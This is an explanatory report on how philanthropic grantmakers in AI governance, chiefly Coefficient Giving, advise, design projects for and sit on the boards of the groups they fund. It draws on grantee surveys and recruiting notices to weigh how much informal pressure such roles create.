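# Grantmakers as advisers, strategists and board members of the AI governance groups they fund

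## Who funds AI governance work and what a grantmaker does

AI governance is research and policy work on how governments, companies and other institutions should direct and restrain the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it takes place in small nonprofit organisations that depend on grants from philanthropic foundations. The foundation employee who finds, investigates and recommends grants in one field is usually called a program officer. Besides arranging grants, program officers in AI governance often comment on the research plans of grantees (the organisations or people that receive grants) and design projects for them to run. Some also sit on a grantee's board or go to work for it.

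An AI governance group may publish reports, draft legislation, brief officials, test what AI systems can do, or train people for government jobs. Much of the field's most influential work relies on philanthropy, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide for prospective grantmakers from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Its examples include *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, and the campaign that stopped a moratorium on AI regulation by US states. The guide is well informed but not independent of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the guide's writer.

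AI governance groups depend on grants because proposals for regulating AI have no natural buyer, and the companies with the most money to spend on the subject are the ones those proposals would restrain. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz is among the field's largest donors, made the related argument in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that companies have very strong commercial reasons to speed up AI but no comparable reasons to make sure it is adopted safely.

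### From first contact to renewal

Suppose three researchers want to found a group to study how governments could inspect large data centres, and they need $600,000 for two years. They might answer a public call for applications. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ran one for AI governance that was open to anyone in academia, nonprofits or industry, or working independently. More recently, Astralis Foundation, a newer and smaller funder, expected to give away about $10 million through its call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first application was meant to take under an hour, and Astralis promised a decision within eight weeks.

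Grantmaking is passive when a funder judges the proposals it receives, and active when the funder designs a project and looks for people to run it. The idea for a data-centre study could just as well have come from the program officer, who then looked for the three researchers. Hazell (2026) describes both kinds in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. Officers look for leads at conferences, and they read new work in the field and ask its authors what they would do with a million dollars. The officer largely decides whom to approach, and people who are passed over may never learn of it.

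Next, a staff member, whom Coefficient calls the grant investigator, considers whether the project would do enough good for its cost, whether the applicants can run it, and what conditions, if any, to attach. Calculation helps less here than in some other areas of philanthropy. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers mostly use personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. Two careful investigators could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about the same applicants. Grantmakers also consult the applicants' former colleagues and neutral experts, because applicants have a reason to overstate their own record.

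An investigator can also change the proposal. According to Hazell, a grantmaker may criticise the applicant's strategy, ask for a budget that gives more to one line of work and less to another, lengthen or shorten the grant, suggest a hire the applicant had not considered, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. The three researchers might end up with a bigger budget, a communications officer they had not planned to hire, and less legal analysis than they first intended. Only the milestones would have to appear in the grant agreement. The other changes are made before anyone signs, so a proposal in the applicants' names can include the investigator's ideas.

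The investigator then writes a recommendation for senior staff. A chief executive can refuse the grant, but sees the case largely through the investigator's account. Hazell points out that a grant that looks obviously good to a specialist may not look so to a chief executive with many other duties, and that a big part of the job is arguing for good grants inside the organisation. Tuna defends this reliance on specialists, and Stanford PACS quotes her on "trusting their judgment because they're closest to the work". Donors can still overrule the specialists, and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, has stopped funding some of the causes Coefficient worked on. After approval, lawyers check the recipient before the funder pays.

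The grantmaker stays in contact with the researchers after payment, and again decides how often. 80,000 Hours says this ranges from once a year to every other week. Near the end of the two years, the researchers will want a renewal, and their staff may lose their jobs if the grantmaker refuses. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours about grantees who were shocked to lose their funding, even though the grantmaker had tried to tell them they were doing badly.

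### Grants, conditions and boards

General support is money that the recipient may spend on any of its work, while a project grant may be spent only on one stated piece of work. This matters a good deal to a small group, because general support lets it change its agenda without asking anyone. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in general support for 163 nonprofits, though these were community, arts and journalism organisations, not AI governance groups.

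A grant condition is a written term that the grantee must meet to receive or keep the money. It might set a milestone or limit the grant to part of the group's programme. A grantmaker's opinion about what the group should study next is not a condition, and the group is legally free to ignore it.

A nonprofit's board of directors is normally its highest authority. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the budget, and oversees the organisation's finances and legal compliance. Each director has a vote and a duty of loyalty, which is a legal duty to act in the organisation's interest. Some boards admit observers, who may attend meetings but cannot vote. A grant does not by itself give the funder any of the board's powers, though the funder can enforce the grant's written terms and decline to renew it. A program officer who joins the board also gets a vote on the board's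 decisions.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff, so they rely on Coefficient, which Tuna chairs, to find and investigate grants. Coefficient also advises other donors and directed over $200 million of their money in 2025, according to Stanford PACS. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all causes, including global health and animal welfare (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

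Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that it gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. In 2017, all donors together gave around $9 million. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024, and says no other AI safety grantmaker is close to its size. These sums include funding for technical research on making AI systems safe, so AI governance groups received only part of the money.

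The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Unlike a foundation with permanent program officers, it takes on people part-time for a month or two to study applications and recommend grants. The Long-Term Future Fund belongs to Effective Altruism Funds, a group of funds that pool gifts from many donors and publish reports on their decisions. Its managers assess applications as they arrive, in AI safety and other areas that affect humanity's long-term future. Longview Philanthropy runs its own AI programme and advises large donors on where to give. A Longview adviser may therefore have to persuade a donor, whereas a Coefficient investigator has to persuade a senior colleague. 80,000 Hours observes that donors who approve grants themselves usually know less about the field and give more weight to whether a grant excites them.

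The OpenAI Foundation is by far the richest of these funders, but so far one of the less active for its size. It controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its wealth consists largely of a stake in that company. The stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, of which $140.2 billion was equity and the rest rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million, or 0.025% of the stake. It has since sped up, approving $1 billion in commitments over eight months of 2026 and paying out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which cites the New York Times. How much of this will reach AI governance is unclear. Of the foundation's three initial programmes, the closest to governance is AI Resilience, which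 supports "practical technical solutions". A governance group that accepted the money would also be funded by the owner of a company it may want to see regulated.

### New money and few people to give it away

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Pollard quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects roughly $40 billion a year. His figure assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list, and Stan (2026) called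 it a projection and not a commitment in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

The estimates cover giving to every cause, and even a small share for AI safety would add billions to the field. Little of the new money is available yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes (2026) stressed in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and its value moves with the share price. Existing funders have some of the same exposure. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. If so, a crash in AI shares could shrink both existing and new funding.

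Funders say they lack people more than they lack money. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, though he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If that is roughly right, and these people direct $1 billion in 2026, they will direct an average of $17 million to $33 million each. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told potential recruits that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

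The shortage changes which groups get money. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough because nobody had time to study them. A delay can have the same effect as a rejection. Coefficient once gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers, and its grantmaker Catherine Brewer told 80,000 Hours that a slower answer would probably have lost them. Coefficient also paused its open call for AI governance proposals in early 2026, and later closed it, partly to give staff more time for active grantmaking, in which they design projects themselves. This left groups with one fewer way to seek funding for their own ideas.

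Both main accounts of the shortage are recruiting pitches, so they call for some caution. The shortage also depends on how much work a funder thinks a grant requires. The Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars on the advice of short-term recruits, who respond to applications and do not set out to create new organisations. Still, only a few dozen people worldwide do the job and one funder provides most of the money, so a group that fails to convince one program officer has few others to try. But an officer with $30 million to place cannot follow every grantee closely.

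### Four roles beyond the grant decision

Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than making grants, including strategic advice to grantees. As an adviser, a grantmaker comments on a grantee's plans. He suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills, and it did. As a strategist, a grantmaker decides what work the field needs and looks for people to do it, as in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives. A board member from the funder helps govern the grantee. Tuna, a donor and chair rather than a program officer, sits on the board of GiveWell, which receives money from Coefficient and Good Ventures but works on global health, not AI. Other people move from a funder to a group that depends on it, including the former Coefficient employee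 who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide.

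## Advice from the person who also decides on the grant

Advice is a grantmaker's suggestion about a grantee's own work. The grantee may decline it without breaking any written term. Grantmakers do several similar things, often in the same phone call. If the agreement with the three researchers on the two-year grant to study data-centre inspections requires a report by June, that is a grant condition. If the grantmaker asks them to speak at a conference, that is a request, since the talk is mainly for the funder's benefit. In a progress review, the two sides compare the work so far with what they agreed at the start, and the result may count when the grant comes up for renewal.

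A grantmaker's advice most resembles a peer's comment. A professor who reads the researchers' plan might suggest the same change, but the professor cannot refuse to renew their grant. One test is whether the grantee would have followed the same advice from an equally expert person with no say over money. If so, the advice was convincing by itself. If not, the grantee followed it at least partly to stay on good terms with the funder, even if the grantmaker never meant to apply pressure. Either way the grantmaker has informal influence, because its advice caused a change that no grant condition required.

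Nobody can run this test directly, because the grantee hears the suggestion from someone who does control money. The evidence has to be indirect, such as whether the grantee asked for reasons, looked for a second opinion, or has ever turned down a suggestion from the same grantmaker. The imagined expert must also be talking about the merits of the work. A consultant with no grants to give might warn the researchers that no funder will pay for a study of inspections. If the researchers then drop the study, they are still responding to funders.

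### A research question, an introduction and a draft

Suppose the grantmaker tells the researchers, a year into the grant, that inspecting buildings matters less than tracking the chips inside them, and suggests studying chips instead. If the professor had said this, they would probably have asked for evidence and thought about whether they had the right skills. They might well have refused, because they had already spent a year learning how inspections work. If they would have refused the professor but agree when the grantmaker suggests it, they are agreeing because of the money. A group can easily ignore such a suggestion in the first month of a two-year general support grant, but six months before renewal it will probably take it as a hint about what the funder will pay for next.

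When a grantmaker offers to introduce researchers to an expert, such as a former nuclear inspector, the money usually makes no difference to whether they accept. The meeting takes an hour, and they would accept the same offer from almost anyone. Problems can start after the meeting if the inspector offers to become a paid adviser to the project, because the researchers might find it awkward to refuse somebody their funder recommended. The decision to hire the inspector then needs testing for the funder's influence.

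Comments on a draft vary the most. If the grantmaker points out that a figure is out of date, the researchers will correct it, as they would for any reader. But the grantmaker might also say that a chapter criticising an AI company is too harsh and will put off the officials whom the researchers hope to persuade. That is a tactical judgement on which equally expert people could disagree. The public has an interest in the decision too, because readers will take the published text as the researchers' own view and won't know what was cut. The researchers can come close to running the test here by showing the chapter to a few outside reviewers, without mentioning the grantmaker's comment, and seeing whether any of them raise the same objection.

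### How Coefficient describes the adviser's job

Coefficient Giving treats advice as part of a grantmaker's work on AI governance. In early 2026 it was hiring a program officer or senior program officer to fund polling, media work and campaigns on AI governance. *PO/SPO, Strategic Communications* lists among the duties giving grantees strategic feedback, connecting them with each other and with experts, bringing them together to share lessons, and helping when a project runs into trouble. Hazell also lists helping grantees with organisational strategy and priorities. Advice on strategy can have a wider effect than a comment on one report, because a group's strategy largely determines which reports it writes.

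Coefficient is more explicit about technical research on AI safety. Its technical team had only three grantmakers in late 2025 and expected to give more than $130 million that year. In Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, the team hoped that new staff would let it work more with its largest grantees, including by "suggesting alterations to make their research more impactful". The notice does not show how often grantmakers already did this. It also lists working through research ideas and strategic plans with potential grantees, and explaining Coefficient's research priorities to them. Potential grantees have more reason than anyone to agree, because they do not have the money yet.

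The other notices for governance staff are vaguer. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks), which covers governance, biosecurity and other fields, calls for grantmakers to keep feedback flowing between Coefficient, its grantees and others. That could mean Coefficient listens as much as it advises. Coefficient's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, with a deadline in August 2026, uses the same wording. Its *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation* describes a grantmaker for safety work at AI companies who would mostly set up new projects but would also get to know grantees to understand their work and needs. Coefficient's governance team moved over $140 million in 2025, so grantees have a strong financial reason to take even mild feedback from its staff seriously.

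Three grantmakers described their work more concretely in Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026). Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security in the governance team, meets with grantees to brainstorm ways to strengthen their projects. Trevor Levin, who funds US policy work, described a typical Tuesday that included a call with a grantee to agree on what would count as success for its project. This call was closer to a progress review than to advice, since it set the standard for judging the work later. It may still have changed the work, because a group that agrees to count briefings with officials as success will probably hold more of them.

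The third, Chris Bakerlee, funds biosecurity rather than AI governance, but his account shows how advice and the funding decision can overlap. A fellowship programme called ERA brought him a proposal to train people in AI and biosecurity. He checked its assumptions and track record, gave input on the programme's structure, and recommended the grant less than two months after receiving the proposal. Even if his suggestions were excellent, ERA could not know which ones it could safely ignore, because it received them while he was still deciding.

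Grantmakers often advise applicants while deciding whether to fund them, because the two talk most during the grant investigation. Coefficient Giving says a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the applicant wants to do, what difficulties it expects, and how it would use grants of different sizes. An applicant who has spent 20 hours on this is unlikely to risk the grant by rejecting one suggestion. Hazell found that people treated him differently because he could direct money, and he warned that a badly worded email from a grantmaker can be taken more seriously than the writer intends.

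### What grantees value and what they find hard to refuse

The largest surveys on the subject come from outside AI. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, surveys grantees on behalf of foundations. In July 2016 it also surveyed program officers, choosing one at random from each eligible US foundation that gave at least $5 million a year. Of the 311 eligible officers, 150 (48%) responded. *Program Officer Roles and Responsibilities* (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, 2017) reports that 88% believed their grantees felt comfortable coming to them with a problem, and 70% said they had a considerable or thorough understanding of grantees' goals and strategies. Ninety percent said their foundation's leadership often or very often accepted their funding recommendations, so a grantee has good reason to care about the officer's opinion, even on matters the officer knows little about.

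When Buteau and colleagues asked these officers how they would use extra time with grantees, 60% said they would learn more about the grantees or build the relationship. Only 28% said they would help with technical or procedural matters such as strategy or evaluation. Coefficient's technical team, by contrast, wanted more staff partly so it could suggest more changes to research. The difference is not surprising, because Coefficient's grantmakers are often specialists and about half of the surveyed officers had 40 or more active grants.

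The Center for Effective Philanthropy's grantee surveys are much larger. For *Working with Grantees* (2010), 29,071 grantees of 175 foundations replied, a response rate of 67%. The researchers scored each relationship on five answers: how fairly the foundation treated the grantee, how comfortable the grantee felt raising a problem, how responsive the staff were, and how clear and how consistent the foundation's communications were. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each of several factors was associated with that score when the others stayed the same. On a scale that makes the factors comparable, the funder's understanding of the grantee's goals and strategies had the strongest association, at 0.34, followed by a helpful selection process, at 0.20. The value for pressure to change priorities in order to win the grant was -0.19, so grantees who felt more pressure tended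 to rate the relationship lower.

Buteau, Glickman and Leiwant (2017), in *Relationships Matter*, repeated the analysis with 17,248 grantees of 86 foundations, a response rate of 66.6%. Understanding again came first, at 0.347, and openness about the foundation's own work was almost as important, at 0.322. Pressure to change priorities was at -0.109. The two analyses used different sets of factors, so comparing them doesn't show that pressure fell after 2010. Both pressure figures show only that pressure went with worse relationships, not how many grantees felt it, and a grantee who already dislikes a program officer may be quicker to feel pressed.

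Buteau and colleagues also compared 11,234 responses about 508 program officers at 61 foundations. Grantees' overall relationship with a foundation depended more on which officer they had than on which foundation funded them. For pressure to change priorities, the officer and the foundation mattered about equally. Even if a foundation tells all its staff not to push grantees, some grantees will still have a much harder time than others.

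Sarah Lovan of the McKnight Foundation, one of the officers whom grantees rated highest, told Buteau and colleagues that she shares her experience and ideas but does not presume to know what a grantee should put first. Justin Laing of The Heinz Endowments, another highly rated officer, told the Center for Effective Philanthropy that he says what the foundation thinks and grantees may do things their own way, but that the foundation may stop funding them if their way repeatedly fails. This is honest and probably fair, but a grantee who declines advice takes a risk that one who follows it does not, because the officer shares the blame if the advice turns out badly.

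Grantees want help from people who know their field. *Assistance beyond the grant*, from the Paul Hamlyn Foundation in Britain, reports results for the foundation's grantees and lists the kinds of help beyond money that the Center asks about, including strategic planning advice, advice on the field, and introductions to its leaders. In an earlier study by the Center, more than half of grantees had received no such help and only 10% had received a significant amount, according to *More than Money*, GiveSmart's summary for donors. Grantees had a clearly better experience only if they received a lot of help or help focused on their field, and a little general help was no better than none. Foundations that gave these fuller kinds of help typically had fewer than 30 active grants, while those that gave little or none often had close to 80. These findings are a problem for AI governance, where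 busy grantmakers may be able to offer only occasional advice.

The most detailed account of what grantees find hard to refuse comes from Luminate, a funder whose work is closer to AI governance. The foundation, set up by Pierre and Pam Omidyar, supports work on data rights, independent media and open government. It hired Simply Secure, a privacy nonprofit, to question its grantees in the summer of 2018, when Luminate was still part of the Omidyar Network. Simply Secure held 20 interviews, 17 with current grantees, and received 53 replies to a survey of 122 organisations. The researchers took handwritten notes and used aliases so that grantees could criticise the funder without fear.

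One grantee quoted in Luminate and Simply Secure's *On Trust & Transparency* (2019) said, "What they think is a friendly request can come across as a mandate." Grantees did not always feel able to say no, because they feared that refusing could hurt their funding. Some who would argue with the funder about reporting or measures of success were still unwilling to turn down a casual or personal request, which is perhaps the opposite of what a grantmaker would expect. Disagreements about reporting are an ordinary part of a grant, but there is no agreed way to refuse a favour. Staff also sometimes spoke as advocates with their own views, and when they praised an idea, grantees could not tell whether this was a personal opinion or a sign of what the funder would support.

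Grantees also hid their weaknesses from the staff member in charge of their grant, partly because of the money and partly because they admired the funder and wanted to look successful. Even an expert adviser will give worse advice if they don't hear about a group's problems. Yet Luminate and Simply Secure also found that grantees who were confident enough to push back felt respected and often got what they asked for. Grantees who had close relationships with the staff valued them as expert partners in thinking about their work. Grantees therefore sometimes feared refusing more than the actual risk warranted, and a grantee who never refuses can't find this out.

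### Why surveys for funders may understate pressure

A foundation that asks the Center for a survey has shown some interest in its grantees' opinions. All 86 foundations in the 2017 analysis had commissioned their surveys, as had 149 of the 175 in the 2010 one. The Center chose the other 26 at random to make its sample of large foundations more representative. The Center also receives grants from foundations whose staff it studies. In 2010 it disclosed that it was receiving $500,000 that year from the Hewlett Foundation, which employed one of the five program officers the Center held up as examples. None of this shows that the Center's figures are wrong, and foundations with a bad record could have the most to learn from a survey. But a foundation that puts heavy pressure on its grantees can choose not to commission one.

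The surveys may also miss the people with the strongest complaints. The Center's grantee surveys do not cover groups that refused a grantmaker's advice and then failed to get a grant, and Simply Secure did not question former grantees. GiveWell (2025) included organisations it had turned down in a survey about its grant process, but they supplied only two of the 32 responses. The survey's average satisfaction score of 4.2 out of 5 therefore comes almost entirely from groups that got grants.

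Current grantees have reason to be careful in their answers. The Center promises confidentiality, and in the 2010 data grantees could also reply anonymously, but a group with an unusual project may still worry that its funder will recognise it. The question about pressure covers only changes that a grantee made to its priorities to write a proposal likely to succeed, so it misses advice that comes after the grant. And a grantee who has gradually come to agree with the funder may not remember any pressure.

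The surveys may also overstate pressure. Angry grantees may be more likely to reply than contented ones, and a grantee may describe a fair objection to a weak plan as pressure. Luminate and Simply Secure thought that grantees with very good or very bad relationships with funders might not have taken part. On balance, the surveys probably understate pressure, mainly because they leave out groups that lost or never got funding. None of them gives separate results for AI governance, where refusing a funder may be riskier because there are so few others.

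### The case for listening to a grantmaker

Grantmakers often know things that their grantees cannot easily find out. Wendy Liscow, a program officer at the Geraldine R. Dodge Foundation, told the Center for Effective Philanthropy that "sometimes we can see problems before they see them". Two groups may each plan a study of data-centre inspections without knowing about the other, and the person who receives both proposals can tell them before either hires anyone. Gaps are harder to see than duplicates, because no one has submitted a proposal for the missing work. Chaver began her job at Coefficient by listing the kinds of security research that seemed most necessary and estimating how many people worked on each. A small research group would rarely have the time or contacts to do this.

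If the researchers give up their study because another group has nearly finished the same one, they would also have given it up if a professor had told them. But a professor would rarely know. People send their unpublished plans to a grantmaker because the grantmaker can pay for them, so much of the knowledge that makes the advice valuable comes from control of the money. In a field this small, there may be almost no outsiders with equal expertise. A grantmaker can partly avoid the problem by passing on the fact without a recommendation. If the grantmaker says only that another group is working on the question and whom to call, the researchers can decide for themselves whether a second study would be wasteful or a useful check on the first. The grantmaker cannot always do this, because the other group may have shared its plans in confidence.

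A grantmaker who reads many proposals but does little of the work can have a broad but shallow view. Funders could learn how far to trust their advice by regularly checking whether past advice helped, but few do. Only about a third of foundation leaders and staff in the study that GiveSmart summarises said they always followed up on the help they gave. According to Ellie Buteau, the Center's head of research, just 10% of that group looked for evidence that anything had changed. Without that evidence, a grantmaker may take a grantee's agreement as a sign that the advice was good.

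## Projects designed by the funder and strategy written with grantees

In active grantmaking, the funder supplies the initial plan instead of advising on one that somebody else wrote. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, describes three steps in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). The funder works out a project that would fill an important gap, looks for a suitable founder, and persuades that person to take the money and build it. The plan changes along the way to fit the founder's strengths and opinions.

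Many projects mix active and passive grantmaking. An application may draw heavily on the investigator's suggestions, and a founder may rewrite most of the funder's plan. To judge how much of a project comes from the funder, it helps to ask who chose the question and who could have refused.

### Who chooses the question and who can refuse

A funder has the least say in a project when it only publishes a list of wanted topics. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which had a deadline in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and excluded governance work without major relevance to those risks. It told applicants that knowing its general outlook would probably help them, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Applicants chose their own questions within the range it set, and anyone could ignore the list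 and look for money elsewhere. The three researchers with the data-centre study could have applied without speaking to a grantmaker.

A funder that convenes a workshop chooses the question and the participants, who then propose answers. Hazell gives the example of bringing grantees together to discuss the top AI policy priorities for 2026. Coefficient Giving has a team for projects that matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon, and its staff also convene small groups of senior people and arrange collaborations between them. An invited group can decline, but one whose grant is soon up for renewal has a reason to attend. Groups the funder does not invite have no say. If the participants leave with the same priority, they may have persuaded each other, or the funder may have invited groups that already agreed.

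When a funder specifies a project and recruits its founder, it chooses the question and often much of the method. The founder can easily refuse at the start, because the people a funder wants to recruit usually have good jobs already, but refusing becomes harder later. Suppose Coefficient had designed the data-centre study and persuaded the three researchers to leave their jobs for it. If they then decided that inspections would not work, they would have to tell the only funder that had ever asked for the project. Hazell also mentions pitching a new line of work to an existing grantee, which is less able to refuse than an outsider because it already depends on the funder's money.

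Funders are most deeply involved when they work on strategy with a grantee, deciding together what the grantee, or a whole part of the field, should do over several years. The funder may write less of a strategy than it would of a project specification, but the strategy determines many later projects. Both sides choose the question and can object to the wording, but only the funder can withhold the next grant.

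### From a survey of grants to a search for founders

In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, said it had no concrete list of goals because its expectations were still changing. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy's aim was to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It funded research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, and research and advocacy for the goals it already favoured. It also paid to bring capable people into the field and to train and advise governments and companies.

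Open Philanthropy called this problem "sign uncertainty" because the funder does not know whether success would be good or bad. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. A funder with these doubts has good reason to pay other people to study the questions before it commissions any answers.

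The grants made up to then fit that approach. Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance, and estimated that in 22 of them more than 90% of the money supported governance work. Ten went to a university or think tank for the work of named researchers, such as Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy could choose a researcher without designing the research, but the list alone doesn't show who proposed each project.

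Open Philanthropy admired an older case in which a foundation introduced researchers to policymakers as well as funding them. In this account, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons by Ash Carter and others in 1991. Carnegie's president then arranged for the researchers to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' staff. The resulting programme helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

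Five years later the same funder was much more willing to say what the field needed. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2025 that there were no significant projects for most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI, mainly because funders received no promising applications. His examples included policy work in neglected countries, better reporting of AI incidents, and technology for verifying international AI treaties, which is close to what the three researchers want to study. He thought active grantmaking had gone very well in the past and wanted to expand it dramatically. It takes much more staff time, so he was hiring recruiters to help his team find founders.

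At about the same time, Coefficient Giving advertised a role working on safety frameworks, which are AI companies' written policies on how they will test their models and what precautions they will take as the models become more dangerous. It told candidates to expect to spend most of their time scoping new projects and organisations and headhunting people to run them, rather than evaluating proposals. The work also includes identifying the main safety priorities for AI companies and communicating them. One person could therefore decide what companies ought to do, create an organisation to help them do it, and then recommend a grant for it. A senior hire could lead this whole line of work, which makes that person's judgement unusually important.

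By 2026 Coefficient Giving wanted the same skills for political work. It listed "policy entrepreneurship" among the strengths it wanted in its new US AI policy team, meaning identifying the organisations and ideas that need to exist and finding or developing founders for them. It also wanted people who could build lasting support for AI governance in both parties. Commissioning security software is mostly a choice of technical problem, but a funder that commissions a policy group may also be choosing a side in a political argument, so it matters more whether the founders would have picked that side themselves.

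### Project Tailwind and the OpenAI Foundation

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders, in September 2026. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking announced it in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), writing that when staff think an organisation should exist and does not, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it". Coefficient most wants founders who now work at a leading AI company and could do more good by starting a project.

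Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists initiatives that the funder hopes to support. A grantmaker has endorsed each one, but the list is not meant to be complete, and founders may pitch their own ideas. Both new and existing teams may apply. According to Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the best founders will probably have strong opinions about how to reduce risks from AI. However, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI.

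Coefficient's grants come in three sizes. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million last 9 to 18 months and pay for developing an idea and building a team. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million last 18 to 36 months. Above that, Coefficient is willing to consider $200 million or more for an exceptional team or an organisation with a strong record. Promising candidates send a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient aims to decide quickly. Founders can ask for more money after as little as three months. This helps a project that is going well, but the funder may be judging the project's direction again before the founders have had much time to work it out themselves.

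Tailwind combines a published list with an active search. Alongside the public call, Coefficient Giving is starting a talent scouts programme, paying a bounty for successful referrals, approaching people directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations. The public call lets people outside its network put themselves forward. However, Coefficient does not promise to answer every submission, so they are not assured of the attention that people it approaches directly have from the start.

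Fewer people now check each decision. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Speed helps a founder who has another job offer. But the investigator who designed a project is likely to think well of it, and with only one other approver, somebody less attached has few chances to find a flaw.

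Coefficient also encourages existing grantees to propose bigger plans. One of these grantees was Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Two grantmakers, including Muehlhauser, recommended renewing its funding with $68 million over three years, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four years. Epoch is expanding its data work and adding programmes on the economics of AI. Encouraging a group to expand leaves it far more freedom than giving it a project to carry out, and Epoch may well have chosen the new programmes itself.

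The OpenAI Foundation wants something similar from its first grantmaker for AI model safety. The duties listed in its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* include identifying organisations that need to exist, finding or developing founders, and starting new initiatives with seed money if necessary. The subject is more technical than governance, but it includes independent testing of AI models and industry standards, which regulators may later rely on. The officer makes recommendations to the foundation's board and works with a separate team to give grantees AI resources as well as cash, so a grantee could come to depend on the foundation for both.

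At either funder, a founder would take on a project that the grantmaker thought up. If the OpenAI Foundation created an organisation to test AI models, that organisation would probably have to test OpenAI's models too. Even an honest founder might find it hard to convince anyone that a result showing those models to be harmless was independent. Coefficient also has ties to AI companies, but it does not control one.

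### The argument over passive and active grantmaking

In May 2026 Muehlhauser argued for more AI safety grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He wanted founders for projects such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Several discussions on the forum that year covered the faults of both kinds of grantmaking.

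Critics of passive grantmaking objected that it expects one applicant to see what the field needs, turn that into a project, and be able to run it. Someone who is good at spotting gaps may be a poor manager or may not want to leave an important job, and a capable manager may have no original idea. Neither is likely to send in a good application, so the gap stays open and the funder may never notice it.

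Active grantmaking has drawbacks. Grantmakers are busy, and they can approach only people they know or hear about. A grantmaker may persuade someone to spend weeks on an application, then find while checking it that the person is unsuitable and have to refuse. People also tend to work harder on ideas they came up with themselves. One contributor worried that everyone in AI safety reads the same strategy documents and talks to the same people, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Active grantmaking could make this worse if a few of those people also design the new organisations.

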